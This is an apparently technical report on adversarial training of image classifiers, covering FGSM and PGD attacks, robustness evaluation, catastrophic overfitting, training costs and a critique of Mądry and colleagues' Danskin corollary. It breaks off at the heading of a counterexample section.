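# Adversarial training: what it costs and why it can become unstable

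## How adversarial training works, and what makes a defence parameter-oriented

Adversarial training trains a neural network to resist inputs that someone has altered to fool it. At each step, an attack procedure searches for a small change to the input that makes the network err, and the network then learns from the changed input. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) calls adversarial training the most reliable known defence against such inputs.

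Adversarial training multiplies the computation that training needs because it has to search for attacks. It can also fail in ways that ordinary training does not, sometimes destroying nearly all of the network's robustness within one epoch (a single pass through the training data). Both problems arise because the attacks depend on the network's current weights, which change as the network learns from those attacks. Training therefore has to compute new attacks at every step instead of reusing earlier ones, and this process is not guaranteed to stabilise.

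### Adversarial examples and the objective

An adversarial example is an input that the model gets wrong even though it differs only slightly from one the model classifies correctly. Researchers call the maximum allowed difference the perturbation budget and write it as ε. In most work on images, it limits the change to each pixel value separately. Colour intensities usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. Researchers use a much larger budget, typically a quarter of the range or slightly more, on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that are almost purely black and white.

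The standard statement of what adversarial training tries to achieve comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such pairs drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The network's weights are $\theta$. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations within the budget. $L$ is the loss, which grows as the network's prediction gets worse.

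For fixed weights, the inner maximisation in the formula finds the allowed change to each input that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation then searches for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. If the inner maximum is small for an input, no allowed change to that input can do much harm, however an attacker finds the change.

That guarantee depends on solving the inner problem, which nobody can do exactly for a deep network with a practical amount of computation. The loss has many separate peaks within the range of allowed perturbations. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues attacked five images from each of two datasets, using 100,000 random starting points per image. The attacks ended at peaks that were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that one run of a good gradient-based attack finds a loss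 about as high as such attacks can find. As they acknowledge, there could still be an isolated, much higher peak that gradients rarely lead to.

### Two attacks, and a worked example

The cheapest training attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

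The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written $\nabla_x L$, measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. FGSM keeps only the sign of each value's gradient and moves the value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

A linear classifier with three inputs illustrates how FGSM works. Let its weights be $w=(2,\,-0.2,\,-1)$, with no constant term, and let the input be $x=(0.5,\,0.5,\,0.7)$ with correct label $+1$. The score is $w\cdot x = 1.0-0.1-0.7=0.2$, which is positive, so the classifier is right. The usual logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$, rises as this score falls, so the attacker should lower inputs with positive weights and raise inputs with negative ones. With ε = 0.1, FGSM gives $x_{\text{adv}}=(0.4,\,0.6,\,0.8)$. The new score is $0.8-0.12-0.8=-0.12$, so the classifier is now wrong. Each input moved by only 0.1, but the score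 fell by 0.32, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

The damage grows with the number of input values. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072. At a budget of 8/255, FGSM can shift a linear classifier's score on such an image by about 96 times the average size of a weight. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

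For a linear classifier of this kind, FGSM finds a change that does the most harm possible within the budget. One can then write the worst case into the loss as $\log(1+e^{\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y\,w\cdot x})$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of absolute weights, and train without running an attack. Deep networks have no such formula. FGSM treats the network as linear across the whole budget, so the attack's strength depends on how close to linear the network is over that range.

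Projected gradient descent, or PGD, makes the weaker assumption that the loss is roughly linear over a short distance, and takes several short steps:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $x^t$ is the altered input after $t$ steps. $\Pi$ is the projection, which for a per-pixel budget clips each value to within ε of the original. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can account for curvature in the loss. PGD-10 is PGD with ten steps. FGSM is the special case of one step of length ε from the unaltered input.

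### One training step

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, set the whole procedure out as a short loop. For each batch of training data:

1. Start the perturbation $\delta$ at zero, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at $x+\delta$, move $\delta$ by $\alpha$ along its sign, and clip the result to the interval from −ε to ε. Do this $K$ times.
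3. Hold $\delta$ fixed and update the weights on the altered input: $\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

This is called single-step, or fast, adversarial training when $K=1$ and multi-step training when $K$ is larger. The extra gradient computations in multi-step training account for most of its computation. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a random start and seven steps of two intensity levels each, with a budget of eight levels. Their best network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, 56.1% of images altered by FGSM, and 45.8% of images altered by a 20-step PGD attack.

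The third step in the loop treats the perturbation as a constant, although it depends on the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the derivative of the sign function is either zero or undefined, so gradient descent cannot account for how the attacker will react to the new weights. They tried smoother perturbations that would remove this limitation, but got a much weaker benefit, possibly because those attacks were easier to resist. Mądry and colleagues justified the fixed perturbation with Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation. They concluded from it that the gradient at an exact solution of the inner problem gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. They conceded that their networks are not smooth enough for the theorem and that PGD solves the inner problem only approximately, but they observed that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily throughout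 their runs.

The assumption leaves out that a single update can make an attack out of date, as the three-input classifier shows. Updating it on $x_{\text{adv}}$ with a learning rate of 1 (large, but convenient) changes the weights to about $(2.21,\,0.12,\,-0.58)$. The score on $x_{\text{adv}}$ rises to 0.49, so the classifier now gets that input right. But the second weight has changed sign, so a fresh FGSM attack pushes the second input down to 0.4, where the old one pushed it up to 0.6. The new example scores 0.47, slightly worse for the classifier than the old example's 0.49, though the gap is trivial in three dimensions.

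### What "parameter-oriented" means

In *Learn from the Past*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2023) call the perturbation parameter-oriented because the attack builds it from the current weights. The term is not standard, and the abstract of their revised version drops it. They use it to describe the attack; below, a *parameter-oriented defence* is one that responds to such an attack by updating the same weights the attack was built from. Ordinary FGSM and PGD training fit this definition. So do most of their refinements, since a method that adds a penalty to the loss or a second network as a teacher normally still updates the current weights in response to an attack on them.

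One can measure how closely an attack fits a particular set of weights by computing it on one network and trying it on another. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' network classified 50.0% of test images correctly under a seven-step PGD attack that used its own gradients, and 64.2% when the attack used the gradients of an independently trained copy. The attack therefore transferred only partly between networks. Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison between a network and an earlier state of itself, but on a single photograph of a horse, so it is better taken as an illustration than as a result. A PGD-10 attack on the current weights raised the loss from 2.267 to 2.397 with those weights, but only from 2.306 to 2.345 with the earlier ones.

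Most of adversarial training's strength comes from using perturbations that depend on the network's current weights, so this dependence is hard to give up. Goodfellow and colleagues tried training networks on MNIST with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations. These networks misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM examples, depending on the kind of noise. The error rate was 89.4% for a network with no such training and 17.9% for one trained adversarially. Random changes mostly cancel out and rarely resemble the worst case. Training on adversarial examples made for other networks works better than training on noise, but Mądry and colleagues point out that PGD still reliably finds adversarial examples for networks trained that way.

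Liu and colleagues argue that it also makes training unstable. Write $\theta_i$ for the weights after $i$ updates. The optimisation trajectory is the path the weights follow through the successive steps $\theta_{i+1}-\theta_i$. In their view, consecutive steps become inconsistent and training converges badly because each step responds to an attack tailored to only one state. They propose computing the response from an earlier state of the weights, which the attack did not have access to.

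### Measuring robustness, and mismeasuring it

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specific attack. It is an upper limit on the model's true robustness, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. For example, the same network scored 56.1% against FGSM but 45.8% against 20-step PGD.

Gradient masking can also make gradient-based attacks fail on a model that is not robust. The gradient at an input no longer points usefully towards nearby adversarial examples, though they still exist. One cause is very large logits, the raw output scores that a classifier turns into probabilities. These can push the probability of the correct class close to one, where the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is close to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free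 Attacks*, demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing all its logits by a constant restored the gradient without changing any of the model's decisions, and PGD then found many adversarial examples that it had previously missed.

This failing was common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They also listed warning signs of masking, such as a one-step attack beating a multi-step one, or an attack computed on another network beating one that uses the model's own gradients. They found no such signs in PGD training and believed that it does not depend on masking. Early FGSM training seems to show the second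 sign, though only slightly. The adversarially trained network of Goodfellow and colleagues misclassified 17.9% of the FGSM examples made from its own gradients, but 19.6% of those made from the original, undefended network.

Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning, to make evaluation less dependent on the evaluator's skill. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the logits. FAB also uses gradients, but searches for the smallest change that flips the model's decision. Square Attack only queries the model, without using gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it. On more than 50 models from 35 papers, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 models. Croce and Hein present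 it as a minimum test, and most later work on adversarial training reports it alongside PGD.

### Two kinds of overfitting, four explanations

In adversarial training, "overfitting" can refer to two different failures. In catastrophic overfitting, a term introduced by Wong and colleagues, a network in single-step training suddenly loses all accuracy against PGD, even on the training data, while still resisting the one-step attack it trains on. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, FGSM training from a zero start ended with 85% accuracy on clean images and 0% under PGD. Robust overfitting is slower and also occurs in multi-step training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images peaked at 56.8% and then fell to 48.6%, although the network kept improving on attacked training images. A stronger attack on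 the training set immediately reveals catastrophic overfitting, but detecting robust overfitting requires images the network has not trained on.

Researchers have proposed four explanations of why adversarial training becomes unstable, most of them for catastrophic overfitting. The first treats training as an alternating game in which each side is updated as though the other were fixed. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample in which an update against even an optimal attack raises the worst-case loss. On the curvature view, the loss becomes so sharply curved within the budget that a one-step attack lands on harmless points, which the network then trains on. On the shortcut view, which *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) develops, the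 network learns to recognise traces of the training attack itself, much as a backdoored network responds to a trigger. Pan argues that the weights drift in directions that barely change the training loss but ruin robustness, so training does almost nothing to bring them back.

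## What adversarial training costs in passes, memory and failed runs

Liu and colleagues object that existing defences bring "explicit or implicit" computation costs, such as regularisers computed during training and teacher networks trained beforehand, but they do not say which of these are explicit and which are implicit. In this report, the explicit cost of a defence is the forward and backward passes it uses to generate the training attack. The implicit cost is everything else, including the derivatives a regulariser needs, extra memory, teacher networks, tuning and failed runs. Anyone can work out the explicit cost from the algorithm before training starts. Most of the implicit cost appears only in practice, and published training times often leave part of it out.

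### Counting passes

A forward pass runs a batch of inputs through the network to compute the loss. A backward pass applies the chain rule from the loss back through the layers to compute the gradients. Ordinary training does one of each per batch. Below, "pass" means one forward and one backward pass together.

Each step of PGD needs the gradient of the loss at a point that depends on the step before, so a K-step attack takes K passes, one after another. The weight update takes one more, on the finished adversarial example:

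$$\text{passes per batch} = K + 1$$

Each update takes 1 pass in ordinary training, 2 in single-step training and 11 in PGD-10 training. Over 100 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, ordinary training processes 5 million images and PGD-10 training the equivalent of 55 million. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) counts passes the same way. Some papers leave out the pass that updates the model. *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), for example, puts training with a 40-step attack at about 40 times the computation of regular training. Leaving out that pass makes little difference at 40 steps, but in single-step training it is half the total.

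Measured times follow the number of passes fairly well. When Wong and colleagues timed three methods on the same graphics card, an epoch took 104.9 seconds with a seven-step attack, 25.4 with a one-step attack, and 13.1 with a method that makes only one pass per update. Counting passes gives a ratio of 8:2:1, and the measured ratio is 8.0:1.9:1. In Zhang and colleagues' timings of a larger network, going from three attack steps to ten added 1,579 minutes, or about 226 per step, which is close to the 233 minutes that a whole run of ordinary training took. But the formula ignores the overheads of real programs, and subtracting the attack steps from their totals leaves about 457 minutes, nearly twice the single ordinary run that the formula allows for.

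Passes also differ in how long they take. At each layer, a backward pass normally computes one gradient with respect to the layer's input and another with respect to its weights, and each takes roughly as long as the forward computation. An attack needs only the input gradients, so if the code skips the weight gradients, each attack step takes about two thirds as long as a full forward and backward pass.

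### Three ways to pay less for the attack

Shafahi and colleagues eliminated the separate attack passes. A backward pass on a perturbed batch can deliver the weight gradient and the input gradient together, and standard adversarial training makes no use of the second one when it updates the weights. Their algorithm, Free-m, uses both:

1. Run the batch forward with the current perturbation and backward once, keeping both gradients.
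2. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
3. Move the perturbation by ε along the sign of the input gradient, and clip it to the budget.
4. Repeat on the same batch until it has had m turns, then start the next batch from the perturbation that this one left behind.

Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the number of updates the same as in ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training of a wide residual network took 780 minutes, Free-8 took 785, and training with a seven-step attack took 5,418. Free-8 was about as robust as the network trained with seven steps, with 46.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack compared with 45.8%.

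With m = 8, the network sees each batch eight times in a row and makes only an eighth as many trips through the dataset. Shafahi and colleagues found that large values of m sharply reduced accuracy even in training without attacks. In their adversarial runs, accuracy on clean images fell from 91.5% at m = 2 to 83.9% at m = 10. The perturbation is also always one update out of date, because the gradient in step 3 comes from the weights before step 2 changed them, so Free-m is not strictly a parameter-oriented defence.

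Reusing gradients can also cause problems with batch normalisation, a common network component that rescales a layer's activations using means and variances from either the current batch or running averages. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which trains on a mixture of clean and attacked images, reports that the loss became undefined when the attack used running averages and gradients were reused for the update. When both the attack and the update used batch statistics, training accuracy became implausibly high because images in the same batch leaked information about one another. Shuffling the images between subsets fixed this. Free-m is still used despite these problems. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained its robust models with it to avoid the overhead of PGD.

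Zhang and colleagues kept the many attack steps but made most of them very short. Let $f_0$ be the network's first layer, with weights $\theta_0$. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker needs has two factors:

$$\nabla_\delta L = p\cdot\nabla_\delta f_0(x+\delta,\theta_0),\qquad p=\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_0}$$

Computing $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output, requires a pass through the whole network. The other factor in the input gradient involves only the first layer. YOPO computes $p$ once, holds it fixed for n attack steps that use only the first layer, and then refreshes it with another full pass. YOPO-m-n does this m times, so YOPO-5-3 takes 15 attack steps for 5 full passes. YOPO also adds up weight gradients from the intermediate perturbations, which PGD training discards.

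Zhang and colleagues derived the idea from optimal control theory, where the conditions for an optimal perturbation involve only the first layer's weights once $p$ is known. Holding $p$ fixed is an approximation, because the later layers are nonlinear and $p$ therefore changes with the input. Refreshing $p$ limits this error.

On CIFAR-10, YOPO-5-3 trained a wide residual network in 476 minutes, against 667 for Free-8 and 2,713 for PGD-10, with similar robustness. Fewer passes explain only part of the time saved. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an epoch of YOPO-5-3 takes about as much computation as an epoch of training with a five-step attack, yet the five-step run took 1,574 minutes. Most of that threefold difference must come from YOPO-5-3 needing fewer epochs. Zhang and colleagues also note that Free-m is nearly the same algorithm as YOPO-m-1, except that Free-m updates the weights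 after every replay. When Shafahi and colleagues matched YOPO's network and batch size, Free-10 was as robust as YOPO-5-3.

Wong and colleagues went back to the one-step attack but started it from a random point. They also used two techniques from fast-training competitions: a learning rate that rises and then falls over a short run, and mixed-precision arithmetic. The table shows their training times for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The last three rows are the times to reach 45% robust accuracy.

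| Method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD, original code | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Free-8, original code | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| Seven-step PGD, fast recipe | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free-8, fast recipe | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
| One-step with random start, fast recipe | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

The training times usually quoted from this paper are 80 hours for PGD, 10 hours for Free-m and 6 minutes for the one-step method. Most of that reduction did not come from the one-step attack. The fast recipe and a different network together cut seven-step training time by a factor of 284, and replacing the seven-step attack with a one-step attack cut the remaining time by a factor of only 2.8. Free-8 lost its whole speed advantage over seven-step PGD, because each epoch took an eighth as long but it needed eight times as many. On ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million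 photographs, the one-step method took 12 hours on four graphics cards, and the best Free-m run took 52 hours, or 39 with mixed precision. These times date from 2019 and 2020, on hardware of that period, so the ratios are more useful now than the hours.

### Time and memory in a controlled comparison

Comparing times across papers is unreliable because the networks, schedules and machines all differ. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase. They trained every method for 100 epochs with the same batch size and three random seeds. They used an 18-layer residual network, slightly modified for Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. The table gives mean training times and peak graphics-card memory for seven of the methods.

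| Method | Distinctive feature | CIFAR-10 time (s) | CIFAR-10 memory (GB) | Tiny-ImageNet time (s) | Tiny-ImageNet memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | One step from a random start | 1,902 | 1.39 | 8,129 | 4.56 |
| Free-AT | Reused gradients | 1,979 | 1.40 | 8,293 | 4.57 |
| FGSM-PGI | One step from a stored starting point | 2,647 | 2.54 | 11,200 | 18.57 |
| NuAT | Penalty on inconsistent outputs | 2,937 | 1.90 | 15,309 | 6.58 |
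| GradAlign | Penalty on misaligned input gradients | 5,612 | 2.01 | 35,944 | 6.76 |
| PGD-AT | Multi-step attack | 6,954 | 1.30 | 28,575 | 4.47 |
| PGD-AT-WA | Multi-step attack and weight average | 7,027 | 1.39 | 28,573 | 4.56 |

In Pan and Yao's measurements, PGD-AT took 3.66 times as long as FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 and 3.52 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet. They do not state how many attack steps PGD-AT takes in training, so these ratios are not a direct test of the pass count. If each attack pass takes as long as a training pass, the predicted ratio for K attack steps is (K+1)/2, which is 4 for seven steps and 5.5 for ten. If the attack skips the weight gradients, the predictions fall to 3.4 and 4.6. Seven steps would fit the measurements better than ten, but fixed overheads also lower the ratio, so a ten-step attack with enough overhead would give the same figures.

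Free-AT took slightly longer than FGSM-RS, although it makes half as many passes per update. That makes sense only if it performed about twice as many updates in its 100 epochs. Whether Free-AT appears to save compute can therefore depend on how an implementation counts replays.

Extra attack steps add time but don't raise peak memory, because a program can discard the intermediate results of each step before it begins the next. PGD-AT-WA used the same amount of memory as FGSM-RS on both datasets. The weight average added about 1% to PGD-AT's time on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 GB to its memory, making it one of the additions with the least overhead in the benchmark.

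### Why the other additions cost what they do

GradAlign is much more expensive than its one-step attack suggests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and improving fast adversarial training*, designed it to keep a one-step attack accurate by making input gradients point the same way throughout the perturbation budget. It adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big)$$

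Here $\eta$ is a random perturbation within the budget, cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the penalty takes two input gradients. Reducing it during training requires its derivative with respect to the weights, so the program has to differentiate through those gradients, which is called double backpropagation.

A model with one weight shows the difference. Let the loss be $L=\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$, with $w=2$, $x=1$ and $y=1$. An ordinary update needs $\partial L/\partial w = x(wx-y)=1$. The input gradient is $\partial L/\partial x=w(wx-y)=2$. Changing the input gradient through training requires its derivative with respect to the weight, which is $\partial^2 L/\partial w\,\partial x = 2wx-y=3$. In a deep network, a program computes this derivative by recording the first backward pass as though it were further layers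 of the network, and running backward through the whole record. Training takes extra time and memory because the record is about twice as long as usual and the program has to keep it until the second backward pass has used it.

On CIFAR-10, GradAlign took 2.95 times as long as FGSM-RS but was still faster than PGD-AT. On Tiny-ImageNet, it took 4.4 times as long as FGSM-RS and 26% longer than PGD-AT, even though it was designed to avoid the extra computation of a multi-step attack. Pan and Yao attribute this to the larger images, though the benchmark does not isolate image size from the other differences between the datasets.

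Measuring gradient alignment takes far less computation than training on it. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) track the cosine between the gradient the attack uses and the gradient at the finished adversarial example. Single-step training already computes the first gradient, and extending the backward pass of the weight update by one layer gives the second. They use the cosine to set the size of later attack steps without differentiating it, which avoids double backpropagation.

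Implicit gradients bring in the same second derivatives by another route. A bilevel method does not hold the perturbation fixed during the weight update, but accounts for how the attack would change with the weights. If $\delta^*(\theta)$ is the perturbation that the attack produces against weights $\theta$, the full derivative is

$$\frac{dL(\theta,\delta^*(\theta))}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}+\Big(\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\delta}$$

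Ordinary adversarial training uses only the first term, and for FGSM the sign function makes the second zero almost everywhere. Fast-BAT, a bilevel method from 2022, removes the sign. It approximates the attacker's problem as linear around a starting point $z$, adds a quadratic penalty of strength $\lambda$, and so obtains a one-step solution in closed form:

$$\delta^*(\theta)=\Pi_{\mathcal S}\Big(z-\tfrac1\lambda\nabla_\delta \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,z)\Big)$$

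The attacker minimises $\ell_{\text{atk}}$, for example the negative of the training loss. The resulting perturbation $\delta^*$ changes smoothly with the weights wherever the projection does not clip it, so $d\delta^*/d\theta$ contains the mixed second derivative of $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ with respect to weights and input. For an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the full matrix would have about 11 million by 3,072 entries, or 34 billion for each image. Double backpropagation computes the product of this matrix with a vector without building the matrix, but the update still takes more computation than an ordinary one. The closed form for $\delta^*$ needs only one attack step, whereas differentiating through a K-step attack would mean storing the intermediate results of all K steps.

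A penalty on the network's outputs is simpler but needs more passes. NuAT penalises predictions that differ between neighbouring inputs, so training has to process a second version of each image along with the attacked one. It therefore needs three passes compared with two for FGSM-RS, a predicted ratio of 1.5. The measured ratio was 1.54 on CIFAR-10 but 1.88 on Tiny-ImageNet, which the extra pass alone does not account for. Memory use also rises because training stores intermediate results for both versions until the backward pass.

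Storing perturbations adds little time but can take a lot of memory. An attack that starts from a perturbation found earlier needs fewer steps to become strong. Free-m carries perturbations from one replay to the next, which requires storing them for only a single batch. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) carries them from one epoch to the next, which requires storing one for every training image and realigning them, since random cropping and flipping change how an image appears each time. FGSM-PGI also starts from information accumulated earlier in training, and on Tiny-ImageNet it needed 18.57 GB of memory, compared with 4.56 GB for FGSM-RS.

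FGSM-PGI's extra memory goes to storing perturbations for the whole training set. Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 training images with 12,288 values each, so one set of perturbations at four bytes per value takes 4.9 GB. The extra 14 GB that FGSM-PGI uses there would hold nearly three such sets, and its extra 1.15 GB on CIFAR-10 would hold nearly two sets for that dataset. This memory grows with the size of the dataset, so smaller batches do not reduce it. One set for ImageNet, at the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, would take about 770 GB. FGSM-UAP avoids this storage by starting from universal perturbations, which many images share, and it needed only 4.58 GB on Tiny-ImageNet.

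Using a teacher network moves much of the computation to before the student's training begins. During the student's training, the teacher only runs forward, which adds about a third of a pass per batch if it is as large as the student. But if the teacher was trained with PGD-10 for as many epochs as the student, training the teacher and a single-step student takes about 13 passes per batch in total, compared with 11 for training the student with PGD-10 directly. A teacher saves computation only when it already exists or is used to train several students.

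Liu and colleagues say their method avoids these additions with almost no overhead. For the basic update, the pass count supports this claim. The total stays at K+1 because the method computes the weight gradient at an earlier state of the network instead of the current one. The only new storage is a second copy of the weights, about 45 MB for an 18-layer residual network.

### Tuning, checking and repeating runs

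A reported training time usually covers one successful run with settings already chosen. For each method, Wong and colleagues raised the maximum learning rate as far as they could before training diverged. They then repeated training with different numbers of epochs to find the shortest run that reached 45% robust accuracy. Their 6.3 minutes is the length of that run and excludes the time spent searching for it.

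Teymourian and colleagues argue that tuning for each dataset and network undermines the purpose of fast adversarial training. In the benchmark, one PGD-AT run on CIFAR-10 takes as long as 3.66 FGSM-RS runs. A single-step method as fast as FGSM-RS therefore loses its speed advantage if it needs four full runs to find good settings and PGD-AT needs only one. Multi-step training also has settings to tune, so the comparison depends on how sensitive each method is to its settings. Teymourian and colleagues used one configuration of their own method for all datasets and networks, and the single best configuration from earlier work for each competing method.

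Even with good settings, someone has to check for catastrophic overfitting, because it doesn't show up in the training loss. The usual check is a multi-step attack on a small set of images. Pan and Yao set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept the version of each network that did best against PGD-10 on those images. Running such a check after every epoch would add about 10% to the passes of single-step training, which needs the check more, but less than 3% to those of seven-step training.

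Wong and colleagues used a lighter check, a PGD attack on one small batch of training images, and stopped training when robustness fell. For FGSM from a zero start, stopping early produced a network with 38.9% robust accuracy, whereas the full run would have ended at 0%. But that network classified only 71.1% of clean images correctly, compared with 85.3% for a successful full run with a random start.

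The alternative is to start again. Suppose that each run costs $c$, that it collapses with probability $p$, and that runs are independent. The first run costs $c$ whatever happens, and with probability $p$ one is back at the beginning. The expected cost $E$ of one usable model therefore satisfies $E=c+pE$, which gives

$$E=\frac{c}{1-p}$$

If a third of runs collapse, getting a usable model takes 1.5 times as long as a single run, on average. If half collapse, it takes twice as long. At the benchmark's CIFAR-10 training times, FGSM-RS would still take less time than PGD-AT with no failures, provided that fewer than about 73% of FGSM-RS runs collapsed ($1-1{,}902/6{,}954$) and someone noticed the collapses.

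Noticing them early helps. If a failed run costs only a fraction $f$ of a full one, the expected cost falls to

$$E=c\Big(1+\frac{f\,p}{1-p}\Big)$$

In Wong and colleagues' zero-start example, early stopping ended the run after 7.9 minutes instead of 12.4, so $f$ was about 0.64. If one third of runs collapsed, getting a usable model would take 1.32 times as long, on average, as a single full run.

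Published results rarely provide a good estimate of $p$. Pan and Yao's clearest case is ELLE, a single-step method with a penalty that encourages local linearity in the loss. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 averaged 32.5% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those figures. But one failure in three runs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for the true collapse rate. Against PGD-10, the same networks averaged 50.7% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so none of them can have scored below about 45%. All three would therefore have passed a PGD-10 check. The collapse rate depends on which attack is used to decide whether a model is usable, and a stronger attack takes more compute.

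The formula also assumes that a new random seed gives a fresh chance of success, but some failures come from the settings. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, FGSM with a random start and a step of twice the budget ended at 0% robust accuracy, while a step of 1.25 times the budget gave 46%. If a setting makes every run collapse, $p$ is 1 and repeating the run will never produce a usable model. The settings have to be changed, and each attempt adds another tuning run.

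## The view that alternating attack and defence need not converge

In adversarial training, each attack raises the loss for the current weights, and each weight update then lowers the loss on that attack. These alternating steps do not guarantee that the worst-case loss falls or that the weights ever settle. On this view, the alternation itself makes training unstable, and a better attack would not fix it.

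The strongest support for this view is theoretical. Latorre and colleagues' counterexample undermines the usual justification for a single weight update. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that alternating optimal moves by attacker and defender may never converge, even for a linear classifier.

### Danskin's theorem and a mistaken corollary

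For a single training example, write $g(\theta,\delta)=L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$ for the loss under perturbation $\delta$, and $\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}g(\theta,\delta)$ for the worst-case loss. Let $\mathcal S^*(\theta)$ be the set of optimal attacks, meaning the perturbations that reach this maximum. Danskin's theorem requires the set of allowed perturbations to be closed and bounded, which a per-pixel budget satisfies. It also requires the loss to have a gradient with respect to the weights that varies continuously with both $\theta$ and $\delta$. The slope of the worst-case loss as the weights move in a direction $h$ is then

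$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta)$$

If only one attack is optimal, the worst-case loss has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at that attack, and the standard update is correct. If several attacks tie, the slope of the worst-case loss in any direction is the largest of the slopes that the tied attacks give in that direction.

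Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion. Their corollary was that if any single optimal attack $\bar\delta$ has a nonzero weight gradient $v=\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\bar\delta)$, moving the weights along $-v$ lowers the worst-case loss. To prove it, they put $h=v$ into the theorem, which gives $\phi'(\theta;v)\ge\|v\|^2>0$.

That inequality shows that the loss rises along $+v$, but it doesn't prove that the loss falls along $-v$. It would for a smooth function, but the slope in the theorem is one-sided, and a maximum of several functions can have a kink where it rises in both directions. Putting $h=-v$ into the theorem gives only $\phi'(\theta;-v)\ge-\|v\|^2$, which is a lower bound on the slope, whereas a proof of descent needs a negative upper bound. If another optimal attack has a gradient $u$ with $u\cdot v<0$, the slope along $-v$ is positive and a small update in that direction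 increases the loss.

### The counterexample

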